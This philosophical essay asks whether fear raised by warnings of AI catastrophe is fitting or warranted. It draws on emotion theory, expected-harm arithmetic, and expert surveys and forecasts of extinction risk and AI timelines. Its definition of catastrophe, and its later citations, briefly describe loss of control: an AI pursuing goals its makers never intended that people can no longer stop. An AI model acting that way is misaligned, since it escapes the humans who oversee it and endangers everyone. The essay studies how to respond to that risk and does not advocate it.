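# Fitting and Unfitting Fear in Warnings about AI Catastrophe

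## What it means for fear to fit a danger

Philosophers call fear fitting when the thing feared really is dangerous. People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often frighten their audiences, sometimes on purpose, and whether they are right to do so depends partly on whether the fear is fitting.

A woman meets a loose dog that has already bitten two of her neighbours. It growls, and she is afraid, and her fear fits the danger. She is also afraid of an old spaniel she has known for years, which has never snapped at anyone. That fear does not fit, as she would probably admit. Then a man tells her that an unfamiliar dog across the road attacks people, and she becomes afraid of it. The dog is in fact gentle, so her fear does not fit, but it is a reasonable mistake, since anyone with her information would have felt the same.

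In each case a dog is the particular object of her fear, the thing she is afraid of. Danger is the formal object, the feature that fear attributes to its particular object. The formal object of anger, by comparison, is a slight or an offence. Fear is fitting when its object has the feature, and warranted when the person's evidence supports the fear, even if the object turns out to be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimmer who is afraid of a shark alongside her. Her fear is fitting if the shark is real. If it is a realistic replica that marine biologists are steering by remote control, her fear is unfitting but warranted. The encyclopedia also lists coherence, a weaker standard than either. Someone who fears flying and believes that flying is dangerous is consistent, even though the belief is false and the fear is unfitting.

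The philosopher Justin D'Arms told Scarantino (2016), in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, that a harm must be both likely enough and bad enough to count as a danger. People can choke on cherries, but if that made cherries dangerous, everything would be. He thinks no measurement determines where the threshold lies. Two people can agree on how often heading a football gives children concussion, and on how much damage it does, and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children. D'Arms thinks they disagree about whether a risk of that size merits fear. A rational alien without emotions would understand the harms and their probabilities but would wonder why anyone sets a threshold.

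If that is right, people can agree on how likely a disaster is and still disagree about whether to fear it. It also follows that fear can fit a harm that never happens. The woman was right to fear the growling dog even if it then lost interest and trotted away.

### Fitting emotions that are bad to feel

D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that philosophers had confused two questions about an emotion: whether it fits, meaning that it gets its object right, and whether it is good to feel. The answers often differ. Someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound does better not to feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, even though the wound is disgusting. A parent whose spouse has just died may have to hold back some of the grief the death merits because seeing it would hurt the children. Whether fear fits a danger is likewise a separate question from whether it is useful. Ferguson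 (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, describes a scuba diver whose panic drives her to get out of trouble but also makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely.

D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. Their most fully developed example is envy. To envy someone is to see it as bad that a rival has something good that you lack. Showing that envy is an error would therefore mean showing that you are no worse off when your rival wins the award. Most people think envy is ugly, and many conclude from this that the envious person is making an error, but its ugliness has no bearing on whether you are worse off. You may well be. As Protasi recounts in *The Things We Envy*, D'Arms and Jacobson point out that many human goods depend on relative standing,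 including promotions, victories in sport, and even excellence, since what counts as excellent depends largely on how well other people do. They add that morality may still forbid envy. Someone who replied that relative standing has no real value, which is how Protasi reads Immanuel Kant, would not be committing the fallacy, because that reply addresses what envy is about.

The fallacy is easy to spot when the danger is close. If a theatre is on fire and panic would cause a fatal crush, nobody concludes that the fire is harmless. The same inference is harder to notice when a risk is distant and disputed. A critic observes that frightening talk about some technology makes teenagers miserable, or helps companies that want favourable regulation, and concludes that there is nothing to be afraid of. Advocates can make the reverse mistake when they treat fear as justified because it will get a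 law passed. These effects may settle whether somebody ought to frighten people, but they have no bearing on how dangerous the technology is.

### Shape and size

D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish two ways an emotion can fail to fit, in shape and in size. Fear of the old spaniel, however mild, has the wrong shape because the spaniel is not dangerous. If the woman meets a terrier that nips ankles and then cannot leave her house for a month, her fear has the right shape but the wrong size, because it is too strong. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, give the example of a woman so surprised to find a colleague wearing exactly the same clothes that she falls off her seat and cannot recover for several minutes. The coincidence merits some surprise, but less than she feels. An emotion can also be too weak, as when someone feels only faint unease at a house fire. Mason, in *Dimensions of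 Emotional Fit*, states the requirement as a proportionality condition, under which the strength of a fitting emotion matches the degree to which its object merits it.

Most public arguments about frightening warnings seem to be about how large the danger is. Few people hold that a technology carries no danger. The usual complaint is that others are exaggerating the danger or failing to notice it.

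Achs and Na'aman argue that the fact that something is dangerous also does not settle who should fear it, or when. They cite a remark by D'Arms and Jacobson that fear of a tiger is appropriate when the tiger is nearby and on the loose, but not while you are reading an article about tigers. They also imagine a woman who stopped following the news in January 2022 and in March still fears that Russia will invade Ukraine. The invasion was fearsome, but fear is about the future, and the invasion had already happened.

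### Whether fitting means accurate

On the standard view, fit is to emotions what truth is to beliefs. Fear of the spaniel presents it as dangerous when it isn't, so the fear misrepresents the spaniel much as a false belief would. D'Arms and Jacobson hold a version of this view, as do many other philosophers of emotion. Mason observes that the view appeals partly because it explains fit, which is rather obscure, in terms of truth, which is better understood.

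Naar, in *The Fittingness of Emotions*, accepts that features of the world, such as the danger of a dog, make emotions fitting, but denies that they do so by making the emotions accurate. He argues partly from ordinary speech. When we call a person worthy of admiration, we mean that something about her counts in favour of admiring her. Evidence counts in favour of believing a proposition, but the proposition's truth alone does not. We also say that the fear of the woman at the garden gate was appropriate from her perspective but inappropriate in fact, whereas nobody calls a belief objectively true but subjectively false. And we call actions appropriate as well as emotions. An insulting remark can merit retaliation as much as anger, even though retaliation does not represent anything and so cannot be accurate.

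Naar's remaining argument is that a person who takes a harmless dog for a vicious one, and then fears it, makes two mistakes. She misjudges the dog, and her fear is a further mistake, which is what "inappropriate" criticizes. He compares her to someone who overrates a saucer of mud without wanting it, whose only mistake is the misjudgment. He concludes that fit is a normative relation and that, most plausibly, an emotion fits when there are reasons for it.

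The appeal to ordinary speech seems the weaker part of this. Naar concedes that "fitting" works much like a term of art, so a defender of the standard view can say that the term was introduced to mean accuracy. The thought that an emotion involves more than a representation is harder to answer, and Mason supports it with a case. Tony's fear correctly presents something as mildly dangerous, yet it takes over his whole attention and drives him hard to get away. Something is wrong with his fear that the accuracy of the representation cannot explain. Mason reports D'Arms's reply that the feelings, the attention and the urge to escape together make up the appraisal, so that Tony's fear does present its object as much worse than mildly dangerous. Tony is too afraid on either account, and a warning that gets every fact right can still leave its audience too afraid in the same way.

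Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, also challenges the moralistic fallacy. She grants that we can't infer that an emotion is inaccurate from its consequences or from a duty not to feel it, but denies that the inference fails when the moral complaint is about character. On Aristotle's view, part of being virtuous is having accurate emotions; a brave person fears what is worth fearing, as much as it is worth fearing. Someone who holds that view can infer from the fact that a virtuous person would not feel an emotion that the emotion is inaccurate. The inference requires only that vice and inaccurate emotion go together, not that vice makes the emotion inaccurate.

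Yao's dispute with D'Arms and Jacobson is sharpest over the case of a brave warrior in a battle that must not be lost. D'Arms and Jacobson say that he is best off unafraid even though the situation really is fearful, so virtue here demands an unfitting lack of fear. Yao replies that Aristotle's brave man is instead steady because he sees, correctly on Aristotle's view, that a death in this battle would be a fine one and so less fearsome than other deaths. Someone who thinks Aristotle is wrong about glory disagrees with him about what is valuable, and Yao thinks many arguments about fear are really disagreements of this kind. Even someone who says that bears merit fear is assuming that it is bad to be mauled.

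Yao also allows character to serve as evidence. She borrows a story from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a mother-in-law, M, despises her son's wife as vulgar and noisy. M reflects that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. These traits give her a reason to distrust her contempt, even though she has learnt nothing new about the young woman.

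This seems right, and it makes it harder to show that someone has committed the fallacy. A critic who calls frightened AI researchers hysterical may be reasoning as Yao describes, and so may an advocate who calls the unafraid complacent. Hysteria is partly a tendency to fear things more than they merit, and complacency a tendency to fear them less, so either charge, if true, bears on fit. But someone has to show that the charge is true, and it is hard to see how they could without examining the danger, just as M had to look again. Yao's argument doesn't support the complaint that fear of AI will cause panic or hold back medicine, since that complaint concerns the fear's effects.

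### Warnings of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a disaster of comparable scale, caused by advanced AI through misuse or loss of control. Misuse would include using an AI system to design a pathogen. Loss of control would mean that a system pursued goals its makers never intended and people could no longer stop it. Those who issue warnings claim that a catastrophe of one or both kinds is likely enough to call for action now, though not all of them claim that it is probable. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the most advanced systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone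 Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further and argues for the claim in its title. Politicians, campaigning groups and former employees of the companies have also issued warnings.

Some warnings ask for fear outright, as the climate movement did earlier. At Davos in 2019 the activist Greta Thunberg told her audience, "I want you to panic." Ferguson notes that such a demand could mean that panic fits the danger, that panic would produce results, or that a decent person would feel it. He also interprets it as a call to imagine the harm until one's feelings change. He finds the same call in the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that the fate of future people does not move us by itself and that we have a duty to let it move us. Jonas had a point, since distant harms can move people less than they should.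 But his advice depends on how accurately people imagine the harm, because they can work up a vivid fear of something that is not going to happen.

Someone afraid of a dog can ask the owner whether it is dangerous. Nobody can check a future AI system that way, and an actual catastrophe would provide the answer too late to be useful. The available standard is therefore warrant, meaning what the evidence supports. It leads to two questions about any frightening warning. Does the fear match the probability and severity of catastrophe that the advocate actually believes, and does it match the evidence?

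Whether a warning is honest is a separate question from whether the fear it causes is fitting or justified. Suppose the man at the garden gate privately thinks that the dog might nip someone once a year, but shouts that it is a killer. He has misled the woman even if the dog, unknown to him, is a killer and her fear fits. Whether he has also manipulated her depends on what counts as manipulation. If instead he sincerely believes a baseless rumour about the dog and repeats it without exaggeration, he has been honest with her, but she now fears a dog that neither of them has good reason to fear.

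## How much fear a danger of a given size merits

Mason's proportionality condition rules out fear that is too strong or too weak. Let *d* be how dangerous a thing is and *s* how strongly someone fears it. The fear fits only if *d* is greater than zero and *s* is proportional to *d*.

Mason uses "strength" as a technical term for whichever aspects of an emotion bear on its proportionality. He doesn't say at first which aspects those are, and a pounding heart may not be one of them. He also allows that a range of strengths may often be proportional, so two people can fear the same dog to somewhat different degrees without either being mistaken. But applying the condition requires knowing what *d* measures.

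### Danger as a probability of harm

Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, proposes that the formal object of fear is a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm to something valued. If the harm is practically impossible, you can feel reassured. If it has already happened, it is a loss, and sadness fits better. If it is certain to happen, Blatter suggests that dread, terror or despair would fit better than fear, though he admits this is more controversial. On this account, fear can still fit the warning in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because people might decide not to build it.

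Blatter's main example shows that this probability has to depend on what you know. Your broker calls to say that the stock market has just crashed, and your phone dies before she can say more. You are afraid that you have lost all your money. The money is by now either gone or safe, so no real chance remains either way, yet your fear is reasonable because you don't know which it is. Blatter therefore defines fitting fear in terms of warranted fear. Fear is warranted if your evidence justifies a non-trivial degree of belief in the harm, and it is fitting if it would still be warranted were you ideally informed. He does not specify how much ideal information includes. If it included the future, no fear would be fitting, because you would know how everything turned out.

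Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% is in a similar position to the investor. Undiscovered facts about how AI systems work may already have largely settled whether one will happen. Her 10% describes what she thinks the evidence supports, so it bears on how much fear is warranted.

### Severity, probability, time and control

Neither the severity of a danger nor its probability is enough by itself to determine how much fear it merits. If severity were enough, the bare possibility of an asteroid destroying the earth tomorrow would merit the greatest terror. To show that probability isn't enough either, Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines learning for the first time that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster, and feeling only the slight twinge he gets when his niece is running carelessly round a playground and is likely to stub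 her toe. His reaction is clearly too weak, even if the stubbed toe is more likely than the disaster. Fritz uses "anxiety" broadly, for worry or apprehension about a bad outcome that might happen, and "fitting" to mean warranted.

Another of Fritz's cases suggests that how much fear a danger merits depends on its nearness in time as well as its expected harm, which is its severity multiplied by its probability. You learn in the morning that someone you love will have a dangerous operation today, and you won't hear the result until a minute after midnight. You know no more at midnight than you did at noon, and the possible outcome is no worse. Yet Fritz thinks it entirely fitting to be more anxious at midnight, when the news is about to come. If he is right, a catastrophe that might come next year merits more fear now than an equally probable one thirty years away. But the case may show only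 that nobody would blame you for the extra anxiety, which is a weaker claim.

The philosopher Charlie Kurth holds that anxiety fits only when a person has reason to look further into a threat and to reduce her exposure to it. Fritz replies with the example of a man who watches a child play with a dangerous toy behind an unbreakable transparent barrier. There is a 5% chance that the toy will slip and blind the child in one eye, and the man can do nothing about it. In Fritz's view, if the man attends fully to the danger and stays perfectly calm, his reaction is missing something. Fritz adds that the usefulness of anxiety, like a bribe for feeling it, is irrelevant to whether it fits.

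This seems right, although control can matter indirectly. Engineers who discover they can shore up a weak dam have reason to be less afraid, because the dam is now less likely to fail. But a proper estimate of the probability already includes that effect.

### Eight billion deaths

Expected harm, perhaps adjusted for time, therefore seems to be the best measure of danger. It works tolerably well for ordinary dangers but badly for extinction.

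Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years is 1%, 10% or 95%. Each figure is also any one person's chance of being killed that way. A 1% risk is smaller than the risk a sixty-year-old in a rich country has of dying from ordinary causes over the same ten years. A 10% risk of death would make many patients hesitate to have an operation, and a 95% risk is like a terminal diagnosis.

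The expected number of deaths is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, here eight billion. Even a 1% probability gives 80 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* gives for the Second World War. The table shows how strong fear would have to be if it grew in proportion to expected deaths, on a scale where 100 is the strongest fear a human being can feel.

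| Danger | Expected deaths | Fear merited, if a 1% risk to your own life merits 1 | Fear merited, if a 95% chance of extinction merits 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk to your life alone | 0.01 | 1 | about one ten-billionth |
| 1% chance of extinction | 80 million | 8 billion | about 1 |
| 10% chance of extinction | 800 million | 80 billion | about 11 |
| 95% chance of extinction | 7.6 billion | 760 billion | 100 |

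The third column begins with a sensible, mild fear of a small personal risk and ends with fear stronger than anyone could feel. The last column never exceeds what a person can feel, but only by making a 1% chance of extinction merit faint unease and a risk to your own life merit too little fear to notice. On that scale, even a bear that was almost certain to kill you would merit about a hundred-millionth of a point. Expected deaths in the table vary by a factor of 760 billion, and people cannot feel anywhere near that many degrees of fear. So fear cannot grow in proportion to expected deaths, however well a person reasons.

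Gregory (2026) makes a related argument about happiness in *Take in Your Hen*. Our happiness can't track absolute levels of goodness because the scales of happiness and goodness differ, so it may be most appropriate for our happiness to adapt as circumstances change. Perhaps fear should adapt too. Someone who has believed for years that the chance of extinction is 10% might stay fairly calm and become alarmed only if it rises to 20%. But she would then feel little fear of a danger that has not shrunk.

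One alternative is to let merited fear rise with expected deaths only up to a ceiling, but this can't be right. Someone who lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from 95% to 1% would have no reason to calm down. If a 1% risk to your own life merits 1 unit of fear, one expected death merits 100, and a one-in-eight-billion chance of extinction is enough to produce one expected death. Every probability of extinction that people seriously argue about would therefore merit the maximum fear.

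A gentler curve would add one step of fear each time expected deaths went up tenfold. Compared with a 1% risk to your own life, a 1% chance of extinction would then merit about ten more steps of fear, a 10% chance about eleven and a 95% chance about twelve. Those numbers look more reasonable, but a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which means 8,000 expected deaths, would merit about six more steps, and the bear that is almost certain to kill you only two. Hardly anyone would accept that the bear merits less fear.

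A threshold like D'Arms's avoids these absurdities because it specifies less. In the version that Mason quotes, any danger above the threshold "merits one's complete and immediate attention on avoiding the threat". Fritz points out that any plausible threshold for anxiety must be low enough to include the child with the toy. A 1% chance of extinction is a fifth as likely as that injury and incomparably worse, so it must pass the threshold too. The 10% and 95% chances also pass, but the threshold doesn't determine how much more fear they merit. Complete and immediate attention is also a better response to a bear than to a danger that lasts ten years, because people have to sleep and work during that time.

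The remaining alternative is to say that a greater danger merits more fear, without saying how much more. Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, gives a reason to think such comparisons can be true even when nobody feels the emotion. Reza, who has just learnt that a beloved relative has died, hears two jokes. Neither amuses him, but he can still judge correctly that one is funnier. Similarly, someone too tired to be afraid of anything can see that a 10% chance of extinction merits more fear than a 1% chance.

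Fearing greater dangers more than lesser ones isn't enough, though. Someone who felt slight unease at a 95% chance of extinction and even less at a 1% chance would have ranked the dangers correctly but still be far too calm. Fritz describes feeling only the tiniest twinge of fear on hearing that a hurricane is about to destroy his hometown and probably kill many of his closest friends and family. That is too little fear, regardless of how he feels about lesser dangers.

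The most defensible view probably ranks dangers by how much fear they merit, using clear cases such as the hurricane and the toy as reference points. On that view, a 95% chance of extinction merits at least as much fear as a terminal diagnosis, a 10% chance merits serious fear, and a 1% chance merits more fear than a 1% risk to yourself does but much less than a terminal diagnosis does. These bands are broad, so it will usually be hard to show that a warning is slightly too frightening. It is much easier to show that a warning is far too frightening, as when an advocate who believes in a 1% chance evokes the fear that would suit 95%.

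### The urge to act

Fear also makes people want to act, and Mason argues that this desire has to fit too. A frightened person's goal is to become safe. The psychologist Nico Frijda used the term "control precedence" for the way an emotion's goal takes priority over a person's other goals. For example, when a woman absorbed in a book notices a large dog bounding towards her, her heart speeds up, blood flows to her large muscles, and she forgets the book.

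On Mason's account, her fear is fitting if it represents the dog accurately and if the balance of reasons supports her urge to get away. Only reasons that bear on how fearsome the dog is count. Its large size, aggression and closeness support the urge, while its being a harmless golden retriever counts against it. Mason requires both conditions because a person can meet one without the other. Tony's urge to escape was too strong for a mild danger. Beatrice, another of Mason's characters, feels guilty and sees that she has done something very grave, but she is hardly moved to make amends.

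Some people in arguments about AI are like Beatrice. They sincerely say there is a 10% chance of everyone dying and agree that this would be terrible, but they don't feel inclined to do anything about it. If Mason is right, their fear is too weak even if their estimate is correct.

It is less clear what urge fits a danger that is years away. A racing heart helps a person run from a dog, but nobody can run from something that may happen in 2035. Mason argues that our reasons for fixing our attention on a threat derive from our reasons for wanting to be safe from it, which suggests that a distant danger gives us little reason to think about it constantly. Mason also accepts that an emotion can lack an urge without being defective. For example, a reader's indignation at Severus Snape, the cruel teacher in the Harry Potter books, is not defective because it fails to move her to hold him to account.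 Mason's examples involve fiction and the distant past, but the point extends naturally to the distant future. Fear of a catastrophe that may be ten years off could present it as extremely grave and still be quiet, affecting how someone votes or what work she chooses.

Fritz might object that this still judges fear partly by its usefulness, since people should then feel less urgency where urgency wouldn't help. I don't think it does. The reason not to run from a distant danger is that it isn't here yet, which is a fact about the danger.

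Sometimes a frightened person can do nothing about the danger. Blatter discusses someone who reads that a plane has crashed and fears that her mother was on it. She can't protect her mother, so the urge to act becomes an urge to find out what happened. Many people who are afraid of AI and can't do much about it may be in the same state, which would make them eager to read the next warning.

### Very small probabilities of vast harm

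Fritz thinks that anxiety can be fitting even when the bad outcome is unlikely. In a case he calls Terrible Lottery, someone has entered you in a draw against your will. Your name is on one of a thousand slips of paper, and if it is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting here, and Fritz thinks some would still be fitting with 100,000 slips. He invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a worse penalty.

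That advice seems to imply that any probability, however small, merits anxiety if the harm is vast enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction amounts to eight expected deaths. Should we be very afraid of it?

The lottery doesn't show that we should, because Fritz claims only that it merits some anxiety. He also describes a version of his view that excludes far-fetched possibilities. On that version, identity theft is a fitting object of anxiety and murder by Bigfoot isn't, because he can reasonably believe outright that Bigfoot won't murder him tonight, but not that nobody will steal his identity in the next year. The person in the lottery can't reasonably believe outright that her name won't come up, since she knows exactly how it could. Someone who speaks of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe often has no comparable knowledge of how it could happen, and may mean only that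 he can't rule it out.

This doesn't mean we should ignore very small risks. A government can spend a thousand times as much on one danger as on another without anyone being a thousand times as afraid, so precautions can increase in proportion to expected deaths even though fear cannot. Nor does any of this justify dismissing a 1% chance of extinction as too small to fear, since that is ten times the chance of losing Fritz's first lottery.

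### What the frightened person cares about

Blatter defines danger partly in terms of what someone values. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, gives the person's own concerns a larger role. Like Naar, he denies that fit is a matter of accuracy. He thinks emotions express what we care about and are committed to, so whether an emotion fits depends partly on who feels it. Fear of a growling bear, for example, is fitting if the bear is about to attack and you still want to live.

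If so, no single amount of fear is the right response to a 10% chance of extinction. A mother of small children has more to fear, in one sense, than an old man who has outlived his family and is ready to die. This may also explain why the figures in the table seem so far from what anyone ought to feel. Hardly anybody cares about eight billion people eight billion times as much as about one. The mother fears for herself, her children and her friends, each of whom faces the same 10% risk. She is also concerned for the rest of humanity, but much less than if she feared for each of the eight billion in the same way.

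The drawback of this view is that it seems to excuse indifference, since a man who doesn't care whether humanity survives has that much less to fear. Blatter allows for a stricter standard, based on what people should value. His example is someone who fears losing arbitrary power over others. If such power is morally objectionable, that person shouldn't value it, and by the stricter standard the fear doesn't fit. One could also use this standard to argue that the indifferent man is too calm, because everybody should value humanity's survival.

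Pál-Wallin can give a different answer, because he thinks that whether fear is fitting depends on everything a person cares about. Yudkowsky describes people who would never hurt a child, but who hear that humanity might die out and say that perhaps it doesn't deserve to survive. They have probably not thought about the children. Their other concerns give them reason to be more afraid than they sound, and an advocate can point this out without exaggerating the danger.

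### Why nobody should feel all the fear that fits

Fritz's main conclusion is that it is nearly always imprudent to feel as much anxiety as is fitting. He begins with what he calls the Simple View, that anxiety about an outcome is fitting whenever the outcome would be bad and your evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. You may get cancer, your country may go to war, or your family may lose their jobs. Far too many outcomes like these are possible for anyone to worry about them all.

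He then argues that failing to worry is itself unfitting. If a twinge at the news of ecological disaster is too weak, feeling nothing must be too weak as well. He compares the opposite view to a strange rule about belief. Suppose the evidence makes it rational to be 80% confident of something. Under this rule, you become more irrational as your confidence falls towards zero, but you are not irrational at all once it reaches zero.

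But we have prudential reason to avoid most of this anxiety. Anxiety is unpleasant and worth having mainly when it helps, as when it sends you back to check the stove, and usually it doesn't help. Fritz considers two other possible benefits, that anxiety keeps us in touch with how things are and that it is part of being a good person, and finds neither large enough. Someone who has just finished a book about historical atrocities is better off putting them out of her mind if doing so won't make her worse off later, even though her sadness then ends sooner than the atrocities merit.

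Restricting the demand to things we notice doesn't remove the conflict. Fritz says that one evening news bulletin will mention many outcomes that are both worse and more probable than the injury to the child with the toy. Saying that each danger merits less fear when there are many of them doesn't help either. In his 2023 paper, Fritz imagines a selfish man who learns of a colleague's medical scare, sees his own child being bullied and hears a beautiful piece of music, all at once. He feels nothing about the first two and only slightly enjoys the music, which he would normally love. The music still merits more enjoyment than that. By the same reasoning, AI, wars and pandemics each merit as much fear as they would if the others didn't exist.

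I am less convinced than Fritz that we go wrong whenever we fail to feel a fitting emotion. The hurricane case is convincing because the man is giving his full attention to news about people he loves. If a woman hears about a drought on the radio, feels nothing and goes back to her cooking, she doesn't seem to have made the same kind of mistake. Fritz would say that she has fallen short of an ideal nobody meets, much as nobody's beliefs are perfectly consistent, and that she isn't necessarily to blame.

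Even if Fritz is wrong about her, he has shown that much fitting fear is not worth feeling. Fear of cancer, war and unemployment is fitting too, but nobody thinks we should remind people of these all day. An advocate therefore can't defend a frightening warning just by arguing that the fear is fitting. The advocate also needs a reason to frighten this particular audience, and the most obvious one is that their fear will help prevent the harm. That reason may well apply to a legislator about to vote on AI safety, but it probably doesn't apply to a fourteen-year-old reading the same warning in bed.

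## What the evidence on AI catastrophe supports when experts disagree

A critic who tells the legislator that she is more afraid of AI than the evidence warrants needs some idea of how much fear it does warrant, and so of how likely a catastrophe is. Published estimates range from well under 1% to near-certainty, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they were estimating different things.

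### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, everyone who finished it answered two questions about outcomes similar to human extinction, and there were four wordings in all. The answers varied widely, which the medians do not show. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Of those who were pessimistic on balance, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

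The survey dates from 2023, and its respondents were experts in building AI, not in forecasting. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from May and June 2026. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

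In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised their estimates over three rounds. Of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, they thought AI with dangerous capabilities was the most likely to end in catastrophe, and the table gives their figure for it.

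| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% (medians) |
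| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% (medians) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similarly bad | No date, or 100 years | 5%, or 10% on one wording (medians) |

The highest figures are for the mildest outcomes. A Delphi expert could expect a "catastrophe" by 2030 without expecting anyone to die in it, because $100 billion of damage, which a single hurricane can do, is enough to qualify. Yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance that AI would, within five years, acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. Saeri and colleagues are more careful, noting that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the percentages summarize the experts' beliefs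 and are not calibrated frequencies.

The public was less pessimistic than the experts about the mildest outcome, giving it a 35% chance, compared with 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters.

Prominent individuals tend to give higher figures for the worst outcomes than the panel does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that need not mean extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. That is at least twice the chance the median panel expert gives to a lesser disaster by 2050, even if progress is rapid. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also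 puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and calls that figure "ridiculously high".

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of their book, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. It adds about 8% for other ways AI could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

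Some recent news about expert opinion includes no probability of catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is, because someone could favour slowing or stopping development whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

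### When powerful AI might arrive

The arrival of powerful AI and the arrival of catastrophe need separate estimates, though people often hear that powerful AI is coming sooner than expected and conclude that catastrophe is equally imminent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

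The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project and had published later dates less than three months earlier. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had then given only even odds of one before 2029. The biggest reason they changed their minds was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive model in their previous forecasts, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

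These figures can change a person's probability of catastrophe, though none of them is itself such a probability. Suppose a woman adopts the panel's medians, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and for simplicity considers only those two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If she raises that 20% to 90% because of the new forecast, her probability of catastrophe rises to 9.2%. She has reason to be more afraid because the probability is higher, and perhaps also because the danger is nearer, but she should still think that a catastrophe probably won't happen.

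Lifland and colleagues think the danger is grave. They write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to give it goals people can safely let it pursue. This claim is separate from their forecast, and METR's estimate of the pace of research doesn't support it.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026, *Philosophy of AI*) divides the argument for catastrophe into two premises. The first is that AI will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if it does, it will destroy humanity. The probability of destruction is the probability of the first premise multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Someone who is 80% confident of the first and 50% confident of the second should put destruction at 40%. If she halves her confidence in one premise, the total falls to 20%. If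 she halves her confidence in both, it falls to 10%, a quarter of her original estimate, even though she has dismissed neither.

Many warnings concern only the second premise. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. Neither claim gives the total probability of catastrophe, which also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence and, in Christiano's case, on whether alignment improves first. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but that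 phrase doesn't specify a probability.

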